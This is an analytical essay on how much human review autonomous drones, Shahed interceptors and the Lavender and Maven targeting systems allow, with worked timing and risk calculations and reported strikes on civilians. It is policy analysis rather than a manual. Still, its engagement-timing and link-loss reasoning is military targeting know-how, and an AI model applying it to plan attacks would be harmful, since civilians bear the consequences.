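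Limits on target type depend on recognition software, and they work less well the more the target resembles other things in the area. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for radar emissions and attacks their source. Few civilians operate anything that resembles an air-defence radar, although an airport might. Tanks are also fairly distinctive, but "truck" covers many civilian vehicles and "infantry" covers almost any person.

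A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a mistake. It matters more for software than for pilots, because ten drones running the same program may all make the same mistake, while ten pilots will tend to make different ones. A unit could send two drones, inspect the results with a piloted drone, and only then send the other eight. Near Chasiv Yar, that would have added at least one more ten-minute flight, during which some of the Russian soldiers might have moved.

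The last kind of limit calls off the mission if the timer expires, the drone loses track of its position, or nothing in view matches the target type well enough. The Pentagon's 2023 directive also allows a system to refer the decision to an operator instead, but a drone without a link can only break off. Stopping if civilians appear is the most desirable condition and the hardest to program, because the software must be able to recognise civilians. A drone that could do this would need the other limits much less.

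### How quickly a check goes out of date

Suppose that staff have just examined video of an area behind the front and seen no civilians. Suppose also, with invented figures, that a civilian enters any given square kilometre there once every ten hours on average. If people arrive independently of each other, the chance that at least one has entered since the check is

> 1 − e^(−area × time ÷ 10)

with the area in square kilometres and the time in hours.

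| Area | 10 minutes after the check | 1 hour | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 km² (500 m × 500 m) | 0.4% | 2.5% | 14% |
| 1 km² | 1.7% | 9.5% | 45% |
| 4 km² (2 km × 2 km) | 6.4% | 33% | 91% |

As long as the risk is small, it is roughly proportional to the area multiplied by the time since the check. A commander who needs to search twice the area can keep the risk about the same by halving that time. Doubling each side of a square search area quadruples the area, so it also roughly quadruples the risk if the time since the check stays the same.

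The chance that a civilian enters the search area should be calculated over the whole time from the last check of the area to the last possible attack. If staff check the area 20 minutes before launch, the flight takes 10 minutes and the search lasts up to 15, that time is up to 45 minutes. For an area of one square kilometre, the chance is then about 7%. A commander might accept that for a single mission, but over 50 such missions the chance that a civilian enters during at least one is about 98%.

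A narrow target type reduces the risk to civilians who enter the area. If the software would attack only one in ten of them, the chance of an attack on a civilian is about 0.7% per mission and 31% over fifty missions. The risk is not reduced if the drone attacks everything it detects.

The real risk could be higher or lower. Civilians follow roads and often travel in groups, so a small area with a crossroads may be more dangerous than a large field. The formula also leaves out anyone the check missed, such as a family in a cellar, and an explosion may bring people running to help the wounded before the next drone arrives.

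Searching without a link makes most sense where nobody can watch the area, which is also where the last check is likely to be oldest. A piloted drone could keep the check current by watching the area until the search begins, but a pilot who can see the area that well may also be able to approve the targets, which leaves little reason to let software choose them.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

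On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Meduza, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the drone was one of about six and that none of them transmitted radio signals. Molniya wreckage from attacks on the city contained cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for contact with an operator.

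Ukrainian investigators believe operators sent an experimental Russian drone to a particular petrol station and left it to select its final target there. The operators had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building beside the station and blew up nearby, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

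The evidence comes from one side in the war, and the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. If the account is right, though, the operators had set a quite narrow area and target type. Such limits make an attack more predictable, but they don't make it lawful. By this account, people chose to attack propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, and the software did not misidentify a person as a soldier or take the drone into another district. A drone that had worked perfectly might have killed just as many people.

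The drone's computer held a record of the limits set before launch. It was unencrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images and the code listing what the drone was trained to attack. A pilot's two-second glance at a screen leaves investigators much less to examine.

### Deciding in advance as a form of command

Some researchers argue that setting the limits can itself be real human control, if people do it seriously. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) observes that training can speed up a soldier's reflexes but not the careful reasoning that difficult decisions need. When a machine will act too fast for such reasoning, or out of contact, the commander has to do it beforehand. Devitt proposes that commanders record the result in an "advance control directive", a document governing what the system may do while no one can intervene.

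The model is the medical advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide. A directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it with doctors over time rather than in a single conversation. Devitt would hold commanders to a similar standard. Before signing, they would work with the system in exercises and simulations, with fast engagements slowed down so that they could follow each decision. They would need to know how the system makes decisions and when it halts. A commander who received only part of the relevant information could not take moral responsibility for the result.

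The Chasiv Yar mission would pass this demanding test only if the commander knew how the software responded when it detected someone who was not a soldier.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object to "meaningful human control", the phrase that has long dominated this debate, because it assumes machines with little autonomy and a person managing every step. They prefer "meaningful human command", modelled on how many Western armies already treat junior officers. Under mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army, a senior officer states the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and the constraints, and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. The senior officer is still considered in control of the battle when a lieutenant chooses which house to attack.

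The argument has some force, because much of what went wrong in the attacks described in earlier sections happened hours or years before anyone fired. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado attributed it partly to overly broad criteria for identifying missiles, a fault that a lengthy review beforehand could have caught.

### The objection that nobody judges the target

Critics reply that reviewing a plan is not the same as reviewing a target. Devitt opens the chapter with the campaigner Peter Asaro's condition that a person verifying targets and starting an attack must have enough time to deliberate. An advance control directive provides that time, but the commander can verify only a description, such as "military trucks in this square kilometre this afternoon", and no one verifies the particular truck that the drone attacks.

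The difference matters most for proportionality, the rule in the law of war against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Devitt notes that the law leaves this assessment to the commander's judgment in the circumstances. A commander can estimate in advance the military advantage of destroying a typical truck and how many people are usually near one, but the estimate will be wrong for a truck parked outside a clinic. Supporters can answer that officers already make such estimates when they order artillery fire on an area they cannot see. That comparison is fair if the drone searches for only a few minutes over ground that staff have just examined, but poor if it arrives hours later.

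Devitt acknowledges that the medical analogy also gives critics some of their best evidence. A large body of research has failed to link advance care directives to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and conversations held in advance seldom cover what happens. Devitt answers that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions that people can plan for, and do not change their minds.

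The two cases also differ because a doctor or relative is usually at the bedside to interpret the directive in light of the patient's condition, while a drone has no such interpreter. The patient also accepts a risk to his own life, whereas the people who may die under a commander's directive have not consented. Devitt points out that commanders risk legal liability and lasting guilt, which may well make them more careful, but this gives the civilians no say.

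The two defences of advance control are also hard to reconcile. Devitt counts it as an advantage that a machine cannot depart from its authorised actions, but mission command depends on subordinates who can. A lieutenant who finds refugees in the house is supposed to realise that the general's order no longer fits, and unlike a machine, a lieutenant can stand trial. Devitt's own military example supports the need for flexibility, since a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces at Goose Green in the Falklands War. Hepworth and colleagues partly anticipate this conflict. When they ask whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, they answer "yes and no" for several of them.

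Responsibility is harder to establish afterwards, too. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. A written directive would help to show who authorised what, as the code in the Russian drone did, but it would not record what the drone's sensors detected before it attacked. A drone could store video, but the explosion may well destroy the recording.

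### The Red Cross position

By Devitt's account, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants effective human supervision as well as limits set beforehand, so that someone can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets and apply force to them. Its reason is that users have difficulty anticipating and limiting what such weapons will do. El País's *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) describes the organisation as vehemently opposed to AI weapons with no humans involved, but adds that some experts consider them safer.

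The Chasiv Yar mission, as Kokhanovskyy describes it, meets neither condition, because the drones attacked people and nobody could stop them. A tighter boundary or a shorter timer would not have changed that. The Swedish drone attacked a vehicle, with a pilot on standby and a working link, so it comes much closer to meeting both, provided that the pilot could have acted in time.

Supporters of advance control would say that this rules out autonomy where it is most useful, beyond the reach of a radio link. That may be true for targets 100 km behind the front, but the Chasiv Yar drones flew only three to five kilometres, and cable-guided drones now cover that distance. A unit with ten pilots available could plan the same attack today and keep a pilot watching through every camera.

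## Interceptor drones against Shahed attacks: approval by one click

A crew defending Kharkiv against a Shahed cannot wait an hour or send piloted drones instead, as the unit near Chasiv Yar could have. If the crew is still deciding when the Shahed reaches the city, the Shahed explodes there. Ukraine has responded to this deadline by automating nearly everything that follows the decision to attack.

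### What happens after the click

On 22 May 2026 Brave1, Ukraine's state defence technology programme, reported that an interceptor drone from the Kyiv startup MaXon Systems had passed combat trials in the Kharkiv region (UNITED24 Media, *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*). Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that the operator needs only "one click" to choose a target and that the drone then flies to it by itself (Euromaidan Press, *One click from operator*).

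Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) describes two button presses. The first launches the interceptor, which climbs to a set height and waits. The operator then picks a target on a display fed by radar and presses Start. An autopilot flies the interceptor to the area using beacons and onboard sensors, so jamming satellite navigation doesn't stop it. On the final approach, software from a Dutch company finds the Shahed and steers the interceptor into it.

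Fedorov said the system automates 95% of the process, which could mean at least two things. *Next-generation interceptors*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, applies the figure to the cycle from launching the interceptor to destroying the Shahed. Defence Blog reports that 90 to 95% of interceptions in the Kharkiv test were autonomous, with pilots making only minor corrections. The operator still has to judge whether a radar track is hostile, which neither figure covers.

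The operator bases that judgment mainly on the track's position, speed and heading. In this respect the click is more like the Patriot crews' decisions in 2003 than an FPV pilot's decision to lock on to a truck he can see. With the P1-SUN interceptor from SkyFall, another Ukrainian maker, the pilot gives approval later, after seeing the target. DroneXL (2026), relaying a New York Times report, describes a demonstration in which the pilot flew towards a mock Shahed until its shape was clear on his screen, told the software to follow it, let go of the controls and pressed a button to strike.

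### How many seconds the operator has

Suppose a radar detects a drone 8 km from the power station it is attacking, and the defenders need to hit it at least 2 km out. The equipment takes 4 seconds to display the track, and the interceptor takes 25 seconds to reach the drone. These distances and delays are illustrative, but the two drone speeds used here, 185 km/h and 550 km/h, are more realistic. The first is a commonly quoted figure for the propeller-driven Shahed, and it fits the pursuit speed of 200 to 250 km/h that MaXon chose for its interceptor. The second is the midpoint of the 500 to 600 km/h that Euromaidan Press reports for the jet-powered Geran-4, a Russian variant.

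At 185 km/h the drone covers the 6 km in 117 seconds. Subtracting 29 seconds for processing and flight, as in the formula in the first section, leaves the operator about 88 seconds. A jet drone at 550 km/h covers the distance in 39 seconds, which leaves about 10. The jet is three times as fast, but it cuts the time for review by almost nine-tenths because the processing and flight time stays the same.

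Eighty-eight seconds is longer than the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado. In that time, an operator could check where the track came from, compare it with the flight plans and call a neighbouring unit. In ten seconds, an operator would have time to glance at one track, if they were already looking at the right part of the screen.

Small delays matter a great deal against the jet. If processing took 12 seconds instead of 4, the operator would have about two seconds. The flight time is also optimistic, since MaXon's interceptor would need 24 seconds to cover 2 km at its top speed of 300 km/h, assuming it is already in the air. Launching before choosing a target therefore saves time when the operator has the least, and the interceptor can cruise for up to 70 minutes while the operator decides.

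An interceptor with a top speed of 300 km/h can't catch a drone flying at 550 km/h from behind, so it would have to meet it roughly head-on. MaXon is still planning upgrades against jet-powered drones. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that another Ukrainian interceptor, the STING S, has already shot some down. *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that at least two more companies are testing jet-powered interceptors.

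A faster interceptor doesn't automatically give the operator more time to think. *Planned capacity of 12,000 interceptors a year, under 100 seconds to target* (Vivdych, 2026) describes an American family of interceptors whose fastest model cruises at 540 km/h, or 15 km in 100 seconds. A commander could use the extra speed to hit the attacker farther from the city or to launch later and allow more time for review. After a few near misses, most would probably choose to hit it farther away.

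### Detecting the drone earlier

Every extra kilometre of detection distance adds about 19 seconds of review time against the propeller-driven drone and 6.5 seconds against the jet. The table holds the other assumptions constant.

| Detection distance | Time for review at 185 km/h | Time for review at 550 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km | 88 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 16 km | 243 seconds | 63 seconds |
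| 30 km | 516 seconds | 154 seconds |

The defenders would have to detect the jet just under 20 km away to give an operator the same 88 seconds as against the slower drone. A single radar at the power station may not detect it that far out, because hills and buildings can hide a low-flying drone. Grigoraș and Mușat mention in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* that attackers use terrain this way. A sensor 12 km farther forward would help if the drone comes that way.

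Ukraine combines airborne and ground radars with other sensors and software, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. An operator reviewing an engagement has much less to work out if they receive the drone's whole track since it crossed the front, rather than only a new symbol when it enters the local sector.

### Many drones and one operator

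Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council says the country faces hundreds of enemy drones a day. Fedorov said in spring 2026 that the number of Shaheds was rising by 35% a month, a rate that would double it in about ten weeks if it lasted. According to Defence Blog, Russia increasingly sends its drones in clusters that arrive together from several directions. If they were spread evenly over the night and across a country as large as Ukraine, most operators would have little to do.

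If 12 propeller-driven Shaheds appear at 8 km at the same moment, one operator has 88 seconds for all of them, or about seven seconds each. With 12 jet-powered Shaheds, the operator has less than one second for each. Detecting the propeller-driven group at 16 km would raise the average to 20 seconds per drone.

Earlier detection helps less against a steady stream of drones. If one enters the sector every ten seconds for half an hour, a single operator has an average of ten seconds for each, whatever the drones' speed or the radar's range. If each decision takes 15 seconds, he falls behind even with a longer warning, though he can fall further behind before a drone gets through. The defenders then need more operators or fewer decisions per drone.

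Missed interceptions add to the operator's work. The Council puts the success rate of interceptor missions at more than 60%. At exactly 60%, shooting down ten Shaheds would take about 17 launches on average, if the crew had time to keep trying. The operator would then make about 17 decisions if each launch needed approval, but only ten if each target did. Approving the target makes more sense, because a failed interception rarely gives reason to think the drone was friendly. A second interceptor may also have to be in the air before the first one misses, since a jet-powered drone that survives the first attempt 2 km out arrives 13 seconds later.

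MaXon found in trials that even a highly skilled crew flying by hand could not intercept more than one Shahed at a time. Automatic flight removes that limit. It also makes hiring more operators realistic, because someone who only selects targets doesn't need a pilot's skill. Trained pilots are harder to find than interceptors, according to SkyFall's head of autonomy. A ministry could then assign three operators to different parts of the sky, each with a third of the tracks.

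Developers have mostly planned to give each operator more interceptors. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* reports that Brave1 representatives see one person controlling several at once as the most realistic next step. MaXon's chief executive, Oleksiy Solntsev, wants one operator to run launch stations in different places from tens or hundreds of kilometres away, and compares the arrangement to Patriot. A distant command post might well have the wide view of the airspace that the Patriot crew lacked in 2003. But its operator could also repeat the mistake of the Patriot tactical director who ordered launchers to ready without realising that they would fire.

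### One approval for a whole group

An operator can make fewer decisions by approving several interceptions at once. US Africa Command has tried this in an arrangement called CURTAIN CALL. According to NV's *U.S. tests drone swarms to defend against large UAV attacks*, sensors and cameras monitor the sky and alert an operator, who must give approval before a swarm of defensive drones takes off to form a barrier.

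Equipment for larger groups is in development. The U.S. Army has tested IonStrike, an interceptor with a four-drone launcher, and is working on a launcher for 12. The Army contrasts IonStrike with older interceptors that need one operator per target. Next Gen Defense reports that in a test by the American company Fortem, five interceptors directed by software brought down all five attacking drones without human intervention, although the attackers flew pre-programmed routes.

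Safronov (2026), in *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System*, describes the most ambitious version, which the German company Helsing presented in October 2026 as able to detect and engage hundreds or thousands of drones and missiles at once. The software decides on interceptions "while maintaining human oversight". With 1,000 targets and an 88-second window, ten operators would have less than a second for each target, so oversight cannot mean that a person examines every one. It could mean group approval, a supervisor with a stop button, or limits that people set beforehand. Helsing has signed a contract to supply Contra, and the buyer ought to ask which kind of oversight the system provides.

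Group approval can still be a real review. An operator with 88 seconds for 12 tracks could spend a minute confirming that they all crossed the front together on the same course, and the rest looking for one that doesn't fit. That is probably better than 12 separate seven-second checks, which would repeat the same question about the same formation.

If a group of tracks includes a friendly aircraft, one click would order an attack on it without anyone having looked at it individually. Suppose one track in 1,000 on an operator's screen is friendly, and the software groups tracks without regard to whose they are. A group of 20 then has a 2% chance of including at least one friendly aircraft. Across 50 such groups, the chance rises to 63%.

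Designers can reduce this risk without requiring a click for every track. The software could separate any track whose height, speed or origin differs from the others and require separate approval for it. Each approval should also cover only the tracks on the screen when the operator clicks. If it covered "the northern group" and a Ukrainian helicopter flew into that group 30 seconds later, the operator would have approved an attack on the helicopter without seeing it.

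### What a reviewer could catch

A reviewer in Ukraine mainly looks for the defenders' own aircraft. Those that appear on the screen include fighter jets, which also hunt drones, and long-range drones on their way to Russia. Airliners should not appear while Ukraine's airspace remains closed to civilian flights, as it has been since Russia invaded in February 2022.

Grigoraș and Mușat, of Romania's Land Forces Academy, describe two ways to tell them apart. Electronic identification uses coded replies (IFF) and other measurable traits. Procedural identification compares an aircraft's position and timing with its flight plan. They consider the electronic method more trusted. After the Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns, however, it would be rash to treat a missing reply as proof that an aircraft is hostile. The two methods fail for different reasons, so an operator should use both when there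 is time.

Jet-powered Shaheds are also harder to identify. A helicopter can match the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed, but the jet version flies at 550 km/h, a speed at which fighters also fly, so the operator with ten seconds may have to tell a drone from a crewed jet. If a fighter is chasing the Shahed, radar can confuse the tracks of the two aircraft when they fly close together. An operator might correctly identify the Shahed and click, and the "hostile" label could then move to the fighter behind it.

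The interceptor's own sensors offer a later check that doesn't rely on the same radar. SkyFall's newer P1-SUN Long can lock on to a target up to 1 km away, according to *Ukraine Unveils AI-Powered P1-SUN Long Drone* (Khomenko, 2026). An interceptor flying at 250 km/h takes about 55 seconds to close that last kilometre if it is chasing a Shahed flying at 185 km/h, and about eight seconds if the two meet head-on. A pilot with a good picture could tell a drone from a helicopter in either case, but would have little time to hesitate in a head-on approach.

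Recognition software might also keep an interceptor from locking on to a helicopter. DroneXL reports that SkyFall trained its system on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions. That should make it good at finding Shaheds, but the developers can't use footage of Shaheds to measure how often it would mistake something else for one. They need footage of helicopters, light aircraft and fighters, filmed from the same angles and in the same poor light.

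MaXon's operator can cancel an attack at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media. In the illustrative case, this adds most of the interceptor's 25-second flight to the time for review, giving the operator facing a jet more than 30 seconds in total. But he needs a working link to cancel, and Russia has started fitting jammers to its attack drones. The designers must choose what the interceptor does if the link fails near the target. In closed airspace, continuing the attack is usually better, because breaking off would let a jammer protect every Shahed that carried one.

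Ukraine also wants to export interceptors, and potential buyers include the Gulf states, which have busy airports. A slow track near Dubai could be a private plane with a broken transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic controllers. The operator there might have the same 88 seconds as in Kharkiv but far more aircraft to rule out. Military aircraft are also at risk in the Gulf, as the friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026 showed.

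### The case for automatic launch

SkyFall is already testing interceptors that launch by themselves when a radar detects an attack. Whether this removes human review depends on what the defenders can still decide after launch. If the interceptor climbs and waits for an order, as MaXon's does, automating the launch gives the operator more time. Solntsev says his interceptor has enough energy to chase one target, break off and pursue another, so a mistaken launch needn't waste it.

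Automating the second press is a much bigger step. UNITED24 Media describes a Ukrainian system, Krechet, that assigns targets to launchers by distance and type of threat. When a drone nears the boundary at which a weapon must engage it, Krechet issues the launch command, and the interceptor attacks without a pilot. Airbus's Bird of Prey interceptor requests permission before it attacks. According to Airbus (2026), "depending on the chosen setup", it then attacks either when the operator grants permission (operator in the loop) or when the operator does not intervene (operator on the loop).

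Grigoraș and Mușat support having a person confirm the identification of a target, with help from AI, and automating the rest of the attack. They argue that operators who have to activate each weapon by hand have less attention for deciding what is hostile, and make mistakes as a result. Their proposal uses human judgment where it helps most. But they go too far in calling the automated part "completely free of human error", since people write the software and set its boundaries, and can set them badly, as with the overly broad missile profile in the Tornado case.

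The argument for going beyond one-click approval rests on jet-powered Shaheds that arrive in clusters. An operator with less than one second per target can't review anything, and requiring him to click would mostly provide someone to blame. It could be better for commanders to decide beforehand that, in a certain block of airspace over the next two hours, interceptors may attack anything that crossed the front below a certain height and doesn't answer on IFF.

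Such pre-launch limits are easier to keep valid in the air than on the ground. A commander who sends a drone to search for trucks can't stop civilians from driving into the area. In closed airspace, most aircraft that might enter the block are on the commander's own side, so he can order them to stay out, or he can switch off automatic attack before they arrive. Both options require reliable communication between the air force and the interceptor crews, which the carrier group in the Red Sea did not have.

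Automatic launch could also waste interceptors. A radar fault can create a false track, as apparently happened in the second Patriot shootdown, and each false track could trigger a launch. Russia could also send cheap decoys to empty the launchers before the real attack. A person who has watched several waves might notice something wrong with the first few tracks and hold fire. Software could learn to do this too, but the attackers would change the decoys.

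For now, several makers and armed forces require a person to approve an interception. The French company Alta Ares, which has sent two interceptor models to Ukraine, does so even though its engagement windows are short, Army Recognition reports. The U.S. Marine Corps says its Anvil drone tracks a target by itself but needs an operator's command to intercept it. DroneXL points out that nobody has said on the record what would happen to the operator's two remaining steps in a very large attack. The pressure to drop them will be greatest then, which is a good reason to write the rules beforehand.

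### Guns and small interceptors

Closer to the target, even a single slow drone leaves very little time. Ukraine's mobile fire groups, gun crews that drive to where drones are expected, used to have about a minute to react. Katola reports that faster Russian drones can cut this to six seconds. Fixed delays could explain why the time fell tenfold when the drones are only about three times as fast. If hearing the warning, turning the gun and aiming take 21 seconds, an 81-second window leaves a minute, but a drone three times as fast shortens the window to 27 seconds and leaves only six.

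A gunner can see and check his target while he aims, but some newer weapons don't allow even that. SECTR, from the American company Talon Avionics, fires 700-gram interceptors at small attack drones. It can detect the sound of their motors up to 100 metres away, including some drones that its radar hasn't picked up, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Develops Acoustic-Guided System to Intercept FPV Drones*. An FPV drone flying at 20 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds. If the system has to hit it 20 metres out, and processing and the interceptor's flight take a second each, a person has two seconds to check the target. One command station can control up to 100 launch tubes, according to Next Gen Defense, so the operator may have to check several drones in those two seconds.

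Ukraine also uses gun turrets with AI. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, says they fire under an operator's remote control, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*. The Ukrainian company Besomar makes an interceptor drone with a shotgun that can fire automatically as well as manually, according to Butterworth-Hayes.

At this range, checking what lies behind the drone, such as a village or the next trench, matters more than checking whose drone it is. A bullet that misses keeps going and can't be called back. A turret that shoots down one of its own side's FPV drones destroys a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment, which is a reasonable loss for protecting a crew.

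The crew of a fixed turret can do this check hours ahead by walking the ground, marking the directions in which people live or work, and blocking the turret from firing that way at low angles. Whoever switches it to automatic then needs to know only whether anyone has moved into the remaining arcs. On a vehicle in a convoy, the background changes as the vehicle moves, so the blocked directions have to come from its exact position and a map, which can mark villages but can't show that the truck ahead has stopped and its crew has climbed out.

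## Lavender and Maven: short reviews where no incoming weapon sets the deadline

Unlike a gun crew with six seconds to stop a drone, an intelligence officer deciding whether a man in Gaza belongs to Hamas can take a minute to think, because the answer will be the same an hour later. Yet one Israeli officer reported spending about 20 seconds on that question before authorising a bombing, less than a quarter of the 88 seconds in the earlier example of an operator facing a propeller-driven Shahed.

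The officer was checking the output of Lavender, software the Israeli army used to pick out suspected militants. The US military's Maven Smart System has a wider purpose and supported strikes on thousands of targets in Iran in 2026. Both systems supply targets but don't fire weapons. Commanders can assign the targets to drones, crewed aircraft, missiles or artillery.

### How a man got on to Lavender's list

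Journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in the Israel-based +972 Magazine in April 2024, drawing on Israeli intelligence sources. He explains in the magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that the software scanned data on more than two million people in Gaza and rated how likely each was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The army then chose a threshold and treated everyone who scored above it as a member. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted intelligence staff when a marked man entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there with his family. Abraham says the army accepted up to 20 expected civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

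People still decided what counted as a suspicious person. In *Expedient or Reckless*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Elliott infers that staff described the attributes of a Hamas member and the software found people who matched them. If the attributes are too loose, such as being male, of fighting age and connected to someone in Hamas's administration, the list will include many civilians. According to the intelligence sources, the army's cyber-intelligence unit loosened the criteria in the first weeks of the war, and Lavender marked 37,000 men.

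### Twenty seconds to check that the target was male

Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which reprints part of the investigation, reports that officers did not have to find out why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male.

The investigation also reported that the army knew Lavender was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong on it. Checking a target's sex could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with only a loose connection to Hamas, or none. Spending an hour on the same check would have found few of the other errors, because an officer needed the raw intelligence and enough time to read it to find them.

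That time was available, because the army could have settled whether a man belonged to Hamas days before a strike. The officer spent only 20 seconds on that question. Who is in the man's house tonight is a separate question, which nobody can answer in advance and which has a deadline, since he may leave in the morning. At ten minutes per man, 50 officers working eight hours a day would have reviewed all 37,000 men in just over 15 days. This would have delayed some strikes, and after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 commanders wanted a lot of targets quickly. One of Abraham's sources told him that the army put quantity ahead of quality.

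The 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their own habit, not a measured average. Abraham claims more broadly on the podcast that for many months officers had to check only the target's sex and the limit on civilian deaths. He calls Israel's campaign a genocide, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he says he wants at least three sources for a serious claim that rests only on testimony.

### The Israeli military's denial

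The Israeli military told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say the software handles only a preliminary stage. Legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine its suggestions in a "target room" and, Mimran says, sometimes reject them.

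Elliott thinks both accounts can be largely true. On his reading, the military describes the tools' intended use and the intended procedure, while the intelligence sources describe what happened under pressure in the first weeks. He points out that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. The accounts would also be compatible if one officer spent 20 seconds on a name and a lawyer later spent much longer on the strike, but the military has published no times for either step.

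Elliott also points to the pace of the strikes. The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time and finds it implausible that they could review so many targets carefully. But ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have nearly 17 minutes for each, so the pace is weaker evidence than he suggests. That may be enough time for a known rocket-launching site, but probably not for a block of flats, where somebody has to work out who lives there.

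In the comments under the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that having a lawyer review every target is good practice but not always feasible, that attacks in defence of troops need no formal estimate of civilian harm, and that Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too readily. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza at that stage, so the main threat to its forces was rockets, and he found it hard to believe that all 3,600 targets were active launch sites. If Elliott is right, the army hurried through many targets that did not impose the deadline that a launcher about to fire does.

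### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. Analysts were then spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, according to congressional testimony by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

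Maven now covers most of the kill chain. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the version that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed. The software takes in data from satellites and other sensors and highlights possible targets in the images. Analysts review the possible targets and send them through the same program to the people who choose targets. Those people then pass the targets to a firing unit. After the attack, the analysts examine the damage. In Iran, Maven also picked the unit best placed to strike and suggested munitions and directions of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

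According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the New Yorker reported that a person needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. As with the Army's trials in Arizona, that count doesn't show how long anyone looked at the evidence between clicks.

Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. These decisions include dismissing targets as well as choosing them, so the goal was not 1,000 attacks an hour.

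The software's reliability affects how much checking it needs. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks only 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Newer versions may do much better. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm there rose after the US introduced the AI, although that alone does not show that the AI caused it.

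### Why a rate is not a review time

The US selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war on Iran, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven, Just Security reports. That is one every 86 seconds. It does not follow that a person had 86 seconds for each, because several people can review different targets at once:

> average time for review = reviewers on duty × length of the period ÷ number of targets

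| Pace | One reviewer | Ten reviewers | Fifty reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour (the Army's goal) | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 a day (Iran, first day) | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 36 an hour (Gaza, first 100 hours) | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 83 minutes |

Keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 30 people on eight-hour shifts. If two people have to check each target independently, the times in the table halve. The times assume reviewers do nothing else.

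The Army's goal looks less absurd if most of the decisions are easy. Suppose a cell of 20 people makes 1,000 decisions in an hour. If all of them need the same care, each gets 72 seconds of one person's time. If 900 are obvious rejections that take ten seconds each, the other 100 can get ten and a half minutes each.

Adding reviewers lets the headquarters spend longer on each target without slowing its pace. Ten people reviewing separate targets for 14 minutes each can still complete 1,000 a day. The 14-minute delay hardly matters for a building, which staff can review months before a war starts.

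None of this shows that the reviews in Iran were adequate. Stanley told Congress that Maven had more than 50,000 users, but he did not say how many of them checked targets or how long they spent doing so. He also said that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets and that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two claims presumably cover different parts of the process, and neither gives a time for human review.

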